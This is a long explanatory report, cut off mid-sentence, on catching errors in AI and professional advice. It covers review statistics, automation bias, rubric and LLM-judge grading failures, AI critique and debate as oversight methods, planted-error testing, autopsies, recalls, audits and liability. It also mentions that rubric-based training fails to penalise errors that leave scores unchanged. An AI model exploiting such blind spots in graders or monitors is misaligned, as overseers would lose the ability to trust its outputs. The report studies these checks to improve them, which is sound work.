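In a large business deal, the other side's lawyers also read the contract. They may catch a mistake that would hurt their client, but they have less reason to mention one that helps it. Private advice usually has no second reader. If a chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that he has no claim against his landlord, the landlord will never see the answer, and would not want to correct it if he did.

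A mistake in a will may stay hidden until the person who could have corrected it is dead. Suppose a man in England asks a chatbot how to sign his will and reads that any two adults can witness it. He is leaving his house to his daughter, and he asks her and a neighbour to be the witnesses. The will is valid, but under English law a gift to one of the two necessary witnesses fails, so his daughter does not get the house under the will. She may find out twenty years later, when a solicitor reads the will after the funeral. Her father could have fixed the problem while he was alive by signing a new will in front of two neighbours.

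## Review by people and by AI before an output is used

Checking an output before anyone relies on it is the obvious remedy for errors that otherwise surface years later or never. A solicitor who read the will before the man signed it, for example, would probably have asked who would witness it. How well checking works depends partly on how rare the errors are.

Suppose an organisation produces 10,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer catches 70% of the wrong ones and mistakenly flags 5% of the rest. She catches 35 errors and lets 15 through. She also flags about 498 correct outputs, so only 7% of her flags are right. In general,

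share of flags that are right = *p* × *s* / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

where *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *s* is the reviewer's sensitivity and *f* is the share of correct outputs she flags. If 10% of the outputs were wrong, 61% of the same reviewer's flags would be right.

Her work still has value, because the outputs she passes have an error rate of 0.16%, down from 0.5%. But someone has to deal with the flags, and a colleague who finds that 14 out of every 15 are groundless may start to dismiss them all. If he instead "corrects" 2% of the outputs that were right, he adds ten new errors. A checker can also notice an error and fail to remove it. The NHS checker saw the false diagnosis but then saved the wrong draft.

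### A second reviewer

Two reviewers who each miss 30% of errors jointly miss 9% if their mistakes are independent (0.3 × 0.3). If they miss the same errors, they jointly miss 30%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. Most pairs will fall somewhere between:

share missed by both = *m*² + ρ × *m* × (1 − *m*)

Here *m* is the share of errors each one misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.5, about 20% of the errors, or ten of the 50, get past both.

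The organisation also has to decide what to do when only one of them flags an output. If the two work independently, the results are:

| Rule | Errors caught, out of 50 | Correct outputs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 35 | 498 | 7% |
| Two reviewers, either can flag | 46 | 970 | 4% |
| Two reviewers, both must flag | 25 | 25 | 50% |

Two reviewers make some of the same mistakes when they trained in the same place, read the same draft, or know that a colleague has already approved it. Both are likely to miss an error of omission. Two copies of one AI model probably share even more mistakes. Giving the reviewers different information helps. In medicine, for example, one can read the draft while the other questions the patient.

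### When the AI's answer is already on the screen

A reviewer usually sees the AI's answer before forming her own, so her mistakes are not independent of the AI's. People tend to accept a computer's suggestion even when other evidence, including their own judgement, points the other way, which psychologists call automation bias.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a study in which Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University measured AI's effect on 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant read ten past intensive-care cases and rated how worried they were about each patient. Sometimes they had no AI. At other times they saw a predicted chance that the patient would need emergency care, the patient's data with the relevant parts marked, or both.

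Participants' performance was measured by how much more worried they were, on average, about patients who really had an emergency than about the others. Compared with working without AI, this gap grew by 53% to 67% with the most accurate predictions and shrank by 96% to 120% with the most misleading ones. A fall of 100% means participants no longer distinguished the two kinds of patient, and a larger fall means they worried more about the wrong ones. For example, if their average concern without AI was 7 for emergencies and 4 for the rest, a 120% fall would change the gap from 3 to −0.6.

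Some of the cases that the algorithm got wrong were easy for nurses working alone. Showing nurses the marked data did not stop a bad prediction from misleading them, even when the data contradicted it. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar and influenced nurses much more than the marked data did.

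Nearly all the participants were students, and they were rating records with no patient present. The largest losses also come from the cases where the algorithm was most wrong, so they don't show how the tool would usually affect care. The researchers see the focus on these cases as a strength. Their method, Joint Activity Testing, measures people and AI together and reports separately on cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly. Suppose a tool improves performance by 60% in the 95% of cases it gets right, and worsens it by 110% in the other 5%. The average gain of about 50% would hide the cases most likely to kill someone.

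### Showing the arguments for and against

How an AI presents its advice can make people less likely to follow it when it is wrong. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested this with the reporting of illegal content, which EU law requires online platforms to allow. They asked 450 people in Germany to go through a feed of 12 invented posts, two of them illegal, and choose the legal provision each illegal post broke.

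One group had no AI. Another saw a single suggested provision with a short reason. A third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance. Both AI groups received correct advice on one illegal post and deliberately wrong advice on the other.

| | Single suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
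| Chose the right provision when the AI was correct | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was correct | 3 min 24 s | 3 min 56 s |

Taken at face value, these results mean the second design is better overall if the AI is wrong more than about 14% of the time. The threshold could be much lower, because the small difference when the AI was correct may be due to chance. The benefit was largest when the wrong provision was legally close to the right one, which is also when a mistake is hardest to spot.

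The researchers also gave the third group stronger arguments for the wrong provision than for the other options, so its members still had to resist a biased presentation. But some of the other options had only thin or placeholder arguments, and a real system might argue more persuasively for all of them. People in the third group also explained their choices no better, and someone who has to act on a report needs a good explanation as well as a correct choice.

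*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of how people respond to false AI answers. Explanations on their own can make people rely more on wrong answers as well as right ones, whereas links to sources tend to reduce reliance on wrong answers, probably because they make checking easier. General warnings that an AI can make mistakes have weak and mixed effects. Telling people where a particular system tends to fail looks more promising, though few studies have tried it. Blanchard and colleagues also note that most studies record whether people used the answer, but few record whether they doubted it or tried to check it.

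Checking only the answers an AI is unsure about may save time, but it misses the errors the AI makes with high confidence. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, gave three chatbots 60 cases in Indian contract law and asked them to rate their confidence from 1 to 10. Meta AI was wrong with a confidence of 9 or more in 31.7% of the cases, Perplexity in 15.0% and ChatGPT in 6.7%. The prompt told the chatbots to answer as a senior judge and reach a definite verdict, which may have inflated the ratings.

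### Rare errors and fading skills

As an AI improves, its reviewers see fewer errors, and people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. In a 2005 *Nature* study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools, a task that resembles baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff later found that many such misses disappeared when people could correct a hasty answer, so part of the problem may be that people get used to pressing "no".

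The effect may be weaker for legal opinions, which take longer to review than an image, but the survey by John and colleagues suggests something similar. Among 380 Indian law students, those who had come across invented citations several times scored 4.2 out of 5 for how often they checked citations by hand, compared with 2.8 for those who had never come across one. These are self-reports from a single survey, and students who check more will find more invented citations, so the survey can't show whether the checking or the encounters came first.

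Reviewers may also lose the skill they need for the review. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. Doctors found growths that can become cancerous in 28.4% of examinations before the tool arrived, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so changes in the doctors' patients or workload could explain the fall. If the tool did cause the fall, a hospital that counted only the examinations with AI would have missed it.

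Junior staff may never acquire the skill needed to review an AI's work. Drafting fifty contracts gives a lawyer some idea of which clauses ought to be there, so a trainee who has only approved an AI's drafts may not notice that one is missing.

### An hour and a half per case

A thorough review is slow even for a specialist. In *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (2026), Almeida, Borges and colleagues had several AI systems recommend treatment for 72 real patients from a clinic in Brazil. An oncologist then checked every claim in ten of the recommendations, all from one of the best-performing systems. This took her 15 hours and 45 minutes, or about 95 minutes per case. The shortest case took 45 minutes and the longest took two and a half hours.

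The oncologist found 75 errors, an average of 7.5 per case. The most common was a wrong reason for a correct recommendation (17), followed by wrong or imprecise recommendations (15). Twelve needed recommendations were missing. Only two errors were invented references, the kind of error that courts find most easily.

At that speed, checking 10,000 recommendations would take 15,750 hours, or more than nine people working full-time for a year. A doctor deciding whether to follow a recommendation would not need to check every reference, so ordinary review would be quicker but would catch fewer errors. Almeida and colleagues suggest that doctors might prefer to look things up themselves in sources they trust, in which case the AI would not save them much time.

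Only one oncologist did the checking, so nobody knows how many of the 75 a second oncologist would have disputed or how many more they would have found.

### When reviewers disagree

Reviewers can disagree about whether an error matters. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into AI answers to medical questions and asked 12 reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, whether each error would change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Each of 117 answers went to two reviewers, and the two agreed on 81 of the answers (69.2%).

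That sounds respectable, but 80.3% of all the individual judgements were "yes". Two people who said yes 80.3% of the time at random would agree on

0.803² + 0.197² = 68%

of the answers. The published figures imply that both reviewers said yes to 76 answers, both said no to 5, and they split on 36. They agreed that most of the errors mattered, but they hardly agreed at all about which ones did not.

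Agreement also limits how accurate the reviewers can be. If each question has one right answer, at least one reviewer is wrong whenever two disagree. With an agreement rate of *A*, their average accuracy is at most (1 + *A*) / 2, or 85% here. High agreement doesn't guarantee high accuracy, because two reviewers who agree may both be wrong.

Some of these questions may have no single right answer. The reviewers disagreed mostly about four kinds of error, such as sending someone to an emergency department unnecessarily. Most thought this was unlikely to harm a patient, but others counted it as a change in treatment. Without those four kinds, agreement was 84%, and the reviewers were unanimous about some other kinds, including wrong doses.

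An organisation can settle such splits by majority vote or by asking a senior colleague, which gives every case a label but does not make that label ground truth. An AI trained or tested on it may be marked down for an answer that a third of specialists would defend. Recording the split and reporting results separately for the contested cases is more honest. Asking each reviewer which fact would change her mind can also help, since it separates disagreements about the patient from disagreements about what counts as harm.

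### Scoring by rubric

Since specialists are slow and expensive, developers increasingly ask them to write down in advance what a good answer should contain. The result is a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. Another AI model reads each answer and decides which criteria it meets. In HealthBench, a medical test from OpenAI, each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and

score = points earned / total of all the positive points

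Suppose a parent asks how to treat a child's fever with paracetamol, and the answer is graded with a rubric that gives 5 points each for mentioning the child's weight, warning against aspirin, and saying when to call a doctor. An answer that does all three scores 15 out of 15 even if it also recommends ten times the correct dose, because no criterion covers the dose.

Farrow and colleagues measured how often this happens, using questions from HealthBench, its sequel HealthBench Professional, and LiveMedBench, the test built from cases in online medical communities. For each question, they took an answer from OpenAI's model o3 and had another model insert a single error, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction, leaving the rest unchanged. They then scored both versions with the same rubric.

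The most common result on all three tests was a tie. A form of AUC summarises each test's results as the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, counting a tie as half. HealthBench did best, with 0.599. If 60% of its pairs had tied, for example, the original would have won about 30% and the version with the error about 10%. HealthBench Professional was close to 0.5, perhaps because it has about two criteria per question, compared with HealthBench's eleven.

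Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors that rubrics caught least often, although the clinicians had unanimously considered them serious. A rubric's author can guess that an answer might wrongly tell someone with chest pain to wait, but she cannot list every wrong number it might contain. Criteria that named specific facts helped most. In a separate test on pairs of correct and false answers, removing them raised the share of the hardest pairs that tied from 3.6% to 39%.

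The errors were artificial, and the original answers may also have contained mistakes. Such mistakes would explain some of the cases where the version with the added error scored higher, but not why so many scores stayed the same. A high rubric score shows that an answer contains what the rubric's writer thought of, but it is weak evidence that the answer contains nothing dangerous. Some developers also train models on rubric scores, and this training does not discourage errors that leave the score unchanged.

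Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to add a criterion to the rubric for each kind of error. The rubric then caught 90.6% of the invented evidence but only 61.8% of the wrong treatments. It also flagged some real studies as invented, especially ones published after the grading model's knowledge cutoff. The second was to break each answer into separate claims and search for evidence on each. On 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored as ties, this caught about 78% of the inserted errors. But it also found unsupported claims in 55.3% of the original answers, and nobody checked how many of those were real mistakes.

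### Judges that trust an incomplete record

An AI that evaluates another AI's answers is often called a judge. Developers can give a judge reference material to fill gaps in its knowledge, but its accuracy may then depend on whether the material is complete. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) studied this with out-of-date documents in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*. They used internet technical standards because the publisher records which standard replaced which.

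Researchers wrote 48 answers that each cited a standard after another had replaced it. They removed any statement of the replacement from both documents' dates, titles and summaries, and the judge had to notice the error from what remained. In some runs, the judge also received a line from a record of replacements. When that record was correct, four judges each caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors, but a simple lookup program could do as well.

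Shah and colleagues then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 of the outdated standards as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught.

| Judge | Documents only | Documents and incomplete record | The same, with a warning that the record was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
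| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the record than without it, and usually passed the outdated answer without comment. After the record's wording was changed from "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded", judges still missed the outdated answers they had caught without the record. A second random set of deletions gave a similar result.

The warning restored most of the catches for three judges, but it also brought back false alarms. With the incomplete record, GPT-5.5 did not wrongly object to any of 48 standards that a newer standard had updated but not replaced. With the warning, it objected to 8, the same number as when it had no record. It seems to have ignored the record instead of weighing it against the documents.

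A developer could instead run the two checks separately. If a program had looked up the record and GPT-5.5 had read the documents without seeing that record, together they would have caught 47 of the 48 errors. A person would still have to sort out the false alarms. The test covers only one kind of document and one kind of mistake. Legal amendments are often messier, because a new law may change one paragraph and leave the rest in force.

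### Critique and debate between AIs

Unlike a score, an AI critic's list of possible faults in another model's answer shows a human reviewer where to look. Checking a specific suspected fault is quicker than searching a whole document for unknown ones. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that a model trained to criticise code found more bugs than contractors paid to review it, but also flagged problems that did not exist. Contractors working with the critic found about as many bugs as it did alone and flagged fewer nonexistent ones.

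The results were less encouraging in the breast-cancer study, where the oncologist found 75 errors in the ten recommendations she reviewed, even though all ten had already been through an AI fact-checker with access to the web and medical literature. The fact-checker may have removed many other errors, but nobody counted them before it ran. Almeida and colleagues think it might work better if it could see the sources the first system had used.

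In a debate, two AIs argue for different answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018, hoping that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested it in 2024 with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question. AI judges did so 76% of the time after a debate, compared with 48%.

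Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a broader test the same year, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Debate worked better than having a single AI argue for an assigned answer, whether right or wrong. But debate was better than letting the judge answer alone mainly when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On other tasks, such as mathematics, the results were mixed. The debaters in both studies were 2024 models, and newer ones may be better at exposing mistakes, defending them, or both.

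Debate works best when one side can quote something that settles the matter. If two AIs had debated what the woman with the urinary infection should take, neither could have mentioned her methotrexate, because neither had been told about it. They might also share a mistake, in which case neither would challenge it. A debate could show both sides to the woman deciding whether to leave Leeds, but researchers could not test whether it had helped, because they would have no correct answer to compare with her decision.

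### Planting errors to measure a reviewer

The calculation at the start assumed that the reviewer catches 70% of errors. An organisation can estimate the real figure by planting errors that it knows about. Suppose it slips 40 into a batch of 10,000 outputs, and the reviewer catches 24 of them, or 60%. If she also finds 30 real errors, there were probably about

30 / 0.6 = 50

real errors in the batch, and she missed about 20. Forty planted errors give only a rough estimate. Her true rate could plausibly lie between 45% and 75%, which puts the number of real errors between 40 and 67.

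The estimate also assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. If the organisation plants invented drug names while the real errors are missing warnings, the reviewer might catch 60% of the invented names but only 30% of the missing warnings. There would then be 100 real errors, and she would have missed 70 of them. The organisation should therefore also plant omissions, by deleting warnings from correct answers, and report the results for each kind of error separately. To make the planted errors realistic, it could follow Farrow and colleagues, who changed one thing at a time and asked clinicians whether the change mattered.

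A reviewer who flagged everything would get full marks on a test made up only of planted errors. Shah and colleagues avoided this by pairing each outdated citation with correct answers that looked similar, including one that cited the same standard on a date when it was still current. In an early trial, this exposed a judge that objected to almost every citation of an old standard, even when the standard was current on the date given. A hospital could do the same by mixing unusual but correct prescriptions with the wrong ones.

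For years, airports have used software that adds images of weapons to X-ray scans of real bags. The screener learns straight away whether she missed one, so she sees weapons more often and gets the quick, clear feedback that her job otherwise lacks. A hospital could test its reviewers in the same way by planting wrong doses in patients' records, but a planted dose could harm a patient if a nurse acted on it. The hospital has to plant the errors in a copy of the record, or keep a list of them and remove every one the reviewer missed before a nurse reads the chart.

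## Institutions that find errors after the fact

No review catches everything, so institutions also need ways to find errors after someone has acted on them. Finding an error can take years, and whoever notices it may have no way to tell the person who made it.

| Field | Who can discover the error | How soon | Does the finding reach the source? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | The patient, a later doctor, a pathologist | Minutes to decades | Sometimes, if staff file a report | Follow-up of patients who went home |
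| Law | The opponent, a judge, an heir | Weeks in court, years elsewhere | Usually in court, seldom for private advice | A second reader for private advice |
| Education | A later teacher, an examiner, an employer | Months to years | Rarely | Later results linked to earlier teaching |
| Government | The affected person, a tribunal, an auditor | Weeks to years | Only if someone links individual cases to the rule | Checks on decisions nobody disputes |
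| Management | Staff, customers, accountants | Days to years | Seldom, if staff fear the manager | A comparison with what would have happened otherwise |
| Security | Researchers, users, attackers | Days to decades | Usually, through public catalogues of flaws | Any sign of flaws nobody has found |
| Personal advice | The user, or someone the user's actions affected | Days to never | Almost never | An agreed outcome and somewhere to report it |

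### What autopsies find

An autopsy can reveal a wrong diagnosis that nobody suspected. A doctor asks the family for permission, a pathologist examines the body, and someone compares the findings with the diagnosis in the patient's notes. The usual classification divides major missed diagnoses into class I errors, where the correct diagnosis would have changed the treatment and might have affected survival, and class II errors, where it would not have changed the treatment.

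In 2003, Kaveh Shojania and colleagues reviewed 53 sets of autopsies. The median rate was 23.5% for major errors and 9.0% for class I errors, which are missed diagnoses that might have affected survival. These rates do not apply to all deaths, because doctors are more likely to request an autopsy when they are unsure why a patient died. *The medical autopsy as quality assurance tool in clinical medicine* (van den Tweel and Wittekind, 2015) cites the review's estimates for US hospitals. For a hospital that autopsies everyone who dies there, the estimates are 8.4% for major errors and 4.1%, or about 1 in 24 deaths, for class I errors. For a hospital that autopsies about 5% of deaths, they are 24.4% and 6.7%.

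Few hospitals now use autopsies to look for errors. In 1971, the organisation that accredits US hospitals stopped requiring them to autopsy 20–25% of patients who died there. *Autopsies in the United States in 2020* (Hoyert, 2023) reports that the share of US deaths followed by an autopsy fell from 19.1% in 1972 to 7.4% in 2020. The fall is steeper for deaths where an autopsy could expose a doctor's mistake, because most autopsies now follow homicides, overdoses and other external causes. Among deaths from disease, Hoyert's figures imply a drop from about 17% to 3%. In Japan, hospital autopsies fell from 40,680 in 1985 to 6,557 in 2022, according to *Trends in Pathological Autopsy in Japan From 1958 to 2023*.

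Doctors often blame families for refusing, but that does not explain what happened at a teaching hospital in El Paso, Texas. Partida Contreras, Darcy and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the gap*, split the hospital's autopsy rate into two steps:

autopsies / deaths = (consents / deaths) × (autopsies / consents)

In 2025, families signed 48 autopsy consents, and the hospital performed 4 autopsies, or 8.3% of those it had consent for. The consent rate was 6.8%, so the overall autopsy rate was about 0.6%. In 2019, the hospital performed 14 autopsies from 27 consents.

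Partida Contreras and colleagues attribute much of the gap between consents and autopsies to bad paperwork, such as missing signatures and wrongly assessed cases, but paperwork can't explain all of it. Between 2023 and 2025, 140 consents led to 18 autopsies. Only 56 of the consent forms were of low quality, so at least 66 consents with good forms didn't lead to an autopsy.

When an autopsy finds a mistake, the treating doctor may wait months for the report. Van den Tweel and Wittekind write that most reports sit in hospital files as "orphan data" that nobody analyses. They know of no study showing that autopsies improve care. Such an effect would be hard to measure, but a hospital is unlikely to learn much from autopsy reports it never compares with one another.

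### Reports without a denominator

Incident reporting depends on staff recognizing and reporting errors while the patient is still in their care. A nurse has to notice that something went wrong, decide that it counts as an incident, and fill in a form. The hospital's safety team then decides whether to investigate and whether the hospital has to inform an outside authority.

The later of the two HHS OIG studies of hospital harm shows why so few harm events reach regulators. Staff had not considered the event to be harm in 46% of the cases that hospitals missed, according to Fierce Healthcare. In another 18%, the hospital did not normally record such events. Hospitals had captured 94 events and were required to report 15 of them to outside authorities. They reported 5, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. A regulator relying on those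 reports would have learned of 5 of the 266 harm events.

Even complete reporting would supply only the top half of a fraction:

incident rate = incidents / times used

Suppose surgeons report 40 incidents in 100,000 operations with one device and 10 incidents in 5,000 operations with another. The second device has fewer reports but five times the incident rate. Databases of incident reports seldom include the number of operations.

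### The TruDi surgical system

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 its seller Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the software. The device had by then been on sale for about three years, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. The FDA has since received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News (*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, 2026).

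The reports describe at least 10 injuries between late 2021 and November 2025. Most allegedly happened after the system misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. In one case a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Reports rose from about 2.7 a year (eight in three years) to 25 a year (100 in four years), roughly nine times as many. If surgeons also used TruDi nine times as often, the rate of reports per operation did not change. The FDA sometimes receives several reports of one incident, and news of an injury or a lawsuit may prompt others to report. The AI may also have made the system less accurate. The reports fit all of these explanations, and the FDA warns that they often lack detail and cannot establish blame on their own.

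Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that a surgeon was using TruDi when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the injuries and either TruDi or its AI. Integra is right that the reports can show no more than that, so they also cannot show that the AI is safe. To settle the question, investigators would need to know how many operations surgeons performed with each version, and compare the instrument positions on the screen with the real ones.

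Both stroke patients have sued in Texas, and Acclarent denies their allegations. One alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it. Reuters could not verify this because a court order keeps the supporting material private. The same surgeon performed both operations, so the courts may have to separate any effect of the software from his decisions. Lawsuits can uncover evidence that a reporting system lacks, but other hospitals may never see it.

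### Software that missed stolen fentanyl

Staff at Erlanger Baroness, a hospital in Chattanooga, Tennessee, noticed in mid-2025 that a nurse anaesthetist was slurring his words and swaying with his eyes closed. He failed a drug test and lost his job. He later admitted that since March he had been taking fentanyl, a powerful painkiller, left over from operations.

A Tennessee hospital used Sentri7, AI software that compares records of drugs dispensed with records of drugs used or thrown away. When the hospital audited the records of a nurse who had stolen fentanyl, it found about five occasions when Sentri7 had not flagged missing drugs, and other inconsistencies that it should have flagged. CBS News' *At a Tennessee hospital, a nurse stole fentanyl and AI missed it* takes these details from a state nursing board's order. Federal rules require hospitals to report stolen drugs confidentially,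 but no rule required anyone to report that Sentri7 had failed. The failure became public because Tennessee publishes disciplinary orders against nurses and this order happened to mention the software.

The order suggests Sentri7 was still in an "initial learning phase". Speaking generally, an executive at its maker, Wolters Kluwer, said the software has no such phase because the company trains it on 9 to 12 months of a hospital's past data. One outside specialist suspected user error. Another thought such software works less well in operating theatres, where staff record drugs differently. Wolters Kluwer declined to discuss what happened and said it remained "confident in our software".

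Depending on the explanation, another hospital might retrain its staff or go back to checking theatre records by hand. Without a published investigation, it doesn't know which to do.

An earlier study, from 2022, was more favourable. The software detected all 22 nurses whom 10 hospitals already knew had stolen drugs, and it did so between a week and a year and a half sooner than people had. But the lead author worked for the company that then owned the software, and the test could not include thieves whom nobody had caught, which is another case of the selective labels problem.

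### Recalls of AI devices

When a manufacturer finds a fault, it can recall the device, which may mean correcting the software while the device stays in use. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) linked 60 of 950 AI devices cleared by the FDA to 182 recalls. It counted each device in each recall separately, so one fault affecting three devices counts as three recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the 182.

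The recalls tended to come early. About 43% came within a year of clearance, though that share could overstate the pattern, because many of the devices were new and had not had time for a late recall. Allowing for this, Lee and colleagues estimated that about 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year, another 3.1% in the next two years and 1.7% in the two after that.

In one study, devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in the raw figures for 903 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. The association was much less certain after adjustment for other differences. Better testing before sale may prevent some recalls, but neither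 study proves that it does.

Ren and colleagues also searched the FDA's incident database and safety notices from 18 European countries, and found no matching report for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Some manufacturers may have found the fault themselves, and a search by product name can miss reports. Still, a hospital that waited for public reports would have had no warning for roughly half of these devices.

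If the software has been missing tumours, someone has to find last year's scans and read them again, because a recall alone does not help patients who have already been scanned.

### Audits and ombudsmen

An auditor can look for errors that nobody has reported. She draws cases at random from a complete list, obtains the files, and compares each decision with evidence that the original decision-maker did not supply. Physician reviewers did this for HHS OIG, and the method also works for welfare decisions and a chatbot's answers.

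Small samples can easily miss rare errors. If a share *p* of decisions are wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none of the errors is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

With an error rate of 1%, a sample of 50 cases will contain no errors 61% of the time, and a sample of 300 about 5% of the time. An auditor who finds nothing wrong in 300 cases can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%, but a rate just below 1% would still mean nearly 1,000 errors a year in an office that makes 100,000 decisions. She could examine more of the cases that look risky, as long as she also samples the ordinary ones. Otherwise she will find only the kinds of error she expected.

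The standard an auditor applies matters as much as the sample she picks. If an auditor had checked whether Robodebt letters followed the averaging procedure, most would probably have passed. She would have had to compare the letters with payslips and with the law to find the errors.

Ombudsmen usually start from a complaint. They ask the public body for its files, interview officials and report what they find. Because they see complaints from many people, they may notice a shared cause that a tribunal hearing one appeal might miss. But many can only recommend a remedy, and some cannot begin an investigation until someone complains. They also depend on honest answers, which the Commonwealth Ombudsman did not get about Robodebt.

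### Proving an error in court

Someone who sues a doctor or lawyer for negligence normally has to prove that the professional fell below an acceptable standard, and that this caused the harm. A patient can fail to prove the second part even when the doctor clearly made a mistake. In *Gregg v Scott*, an English doctor told a man that a lump under his arm was harmless. It was cancer, and the delay cut his chance of being cured from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim in 2005 because he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment.

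Out of 100 patients in his position, the delay would prevent 17 from being cured, but none of them could prove it. Some US states avoid this result by allowing compensation for a lost chance.

Time limits on lawsuits can also keep courts from examining errors that surface late. In Tennessee, a patient usually has one year to sue after discovering an injury from medical care, but no more than three years from the mistake itself. If a doctor misses a slow-growing cancer that causes no symptoms for four years, the patient loses the right to sue before she knows she is ill.

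The right to sue can expire before any loss occurs. Suppose a solicitor in England, rather than a chatbot, had told the man making his will that his daughter could witness it. English law generally bars negligence claims over financial loss 15 years after the mistake. If the father lives for another 20 years, his daughter loses the house and can't sue the solicitor. But such deadlines also protect people from having to defend themselves after witnesses have died and files have gone, so abolishing them would create other injustices.

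Most injured people never sue. In New York in 1984, about 1.5% of hospital patients injured by negligence filed a claim. Many claims also settle on confidential terms, which prevents other doctors from learning about the mistake.

### New duties for AI systems

The EU AI Act will require companies to look for some of these errors. It classifies AI as high-risk in uses such as hiring, marking exams and deciding who gets public benefits, and in some regulated products, such as medical devices. A company that supplies a high-risk system will have to collect and analyse data on how the system performs for as long as it is in use. Organisations that use the system will have to monitor it and tell the supplier about serious incidents, including deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of fundamental rights.

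The supplier must then report the incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, or 10 days if someone has died. Most incidents involving medical devices stay under the existing device rules. These duties were to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

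The reporting duty depends on someone connecting the harm to the system. If a wrongly refused applicant blames herself, her case will not be reported. The Act also requires companies to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, which may be too short for errors that take years to surface. A missed drug theft like the one in Tennessee might not count as a serious incident if no patient was seriously harmed.

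Ordinary chatbots mostly fall outside the Act's high-risk category. In *The Invisible Ripple Effect*, Haber argues that the Act concentrates on institutions and neglects professionals who use tools such as ChatGPT on their own. Negligence claims cover careless mistakes, so his claim that professional liability presumes intentional misconduct is too strong. But victims still have to notice a careless mistake before they can bring a claim.

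The EU has also revised its rules on product liability, which will cover software and AI in products sold after 9 December 2026. An injured person will not have to prove that the maker was careless, but will generally still have to show that a defect caused the injury. The usual ten-year limit on claims rises to 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. The rules do not cover purely financial losses, so they would not help someone who missed a benefit because of a chatbot's advice.

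The effect of Illinois's AI audit law will depend on what the auditors examine. A company with excellent written procedures can still have a system that gives wrong answers. Auditors are more likely to notice these errors if they sample the answers and find out what happened to the people who received them.

### The costs of finding out

People report fewer mistakes if they expect punishment. Van den Tweel and Wittekind list fear of lawsuits among the reasons doctors do not request autopsies. US aviation deals with this by having pilots send confidential reports to NASA, which cannot punish them. The regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. A hospital could protect staff who report errors in a similar way, but it would still have to tell injured patients what happened, which they may never learn if every report is kept confidential.

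Following people up also requires private information. To learn whether the man who stopped his blood-pressure tablets had a stroke, a chatbot's developer would have to link his conversation to his medical records, perhaps years later. Many users would reasonably object. The developer could ask for consent, but the people who agree may differ from those who refuse. An independent body could hold the records and give the developer only totals, which would reduce the privacy risk but not remove it.

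Liability gives professionals a reason to be careful, but also a reason to protect themselves. In a 2005 survey by David Studdert and colleagues, 93% of 824 doctors in high-risk specialties in Pennsylvania said they practised defensive medicine, for example by ordering unnecessary tests. Insurance costs there were unusually high at the time, and doctors who wanted the law changed may have exaggerated.

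With AI, the law also has to decide who pays. Suppose an AI system is wrong 1% of the time, each error costs a client $20,000, and a lawyer who spends $50 of her time on checking catches 60% of the errors. If she has to pay for the harm, checking saves her an average of

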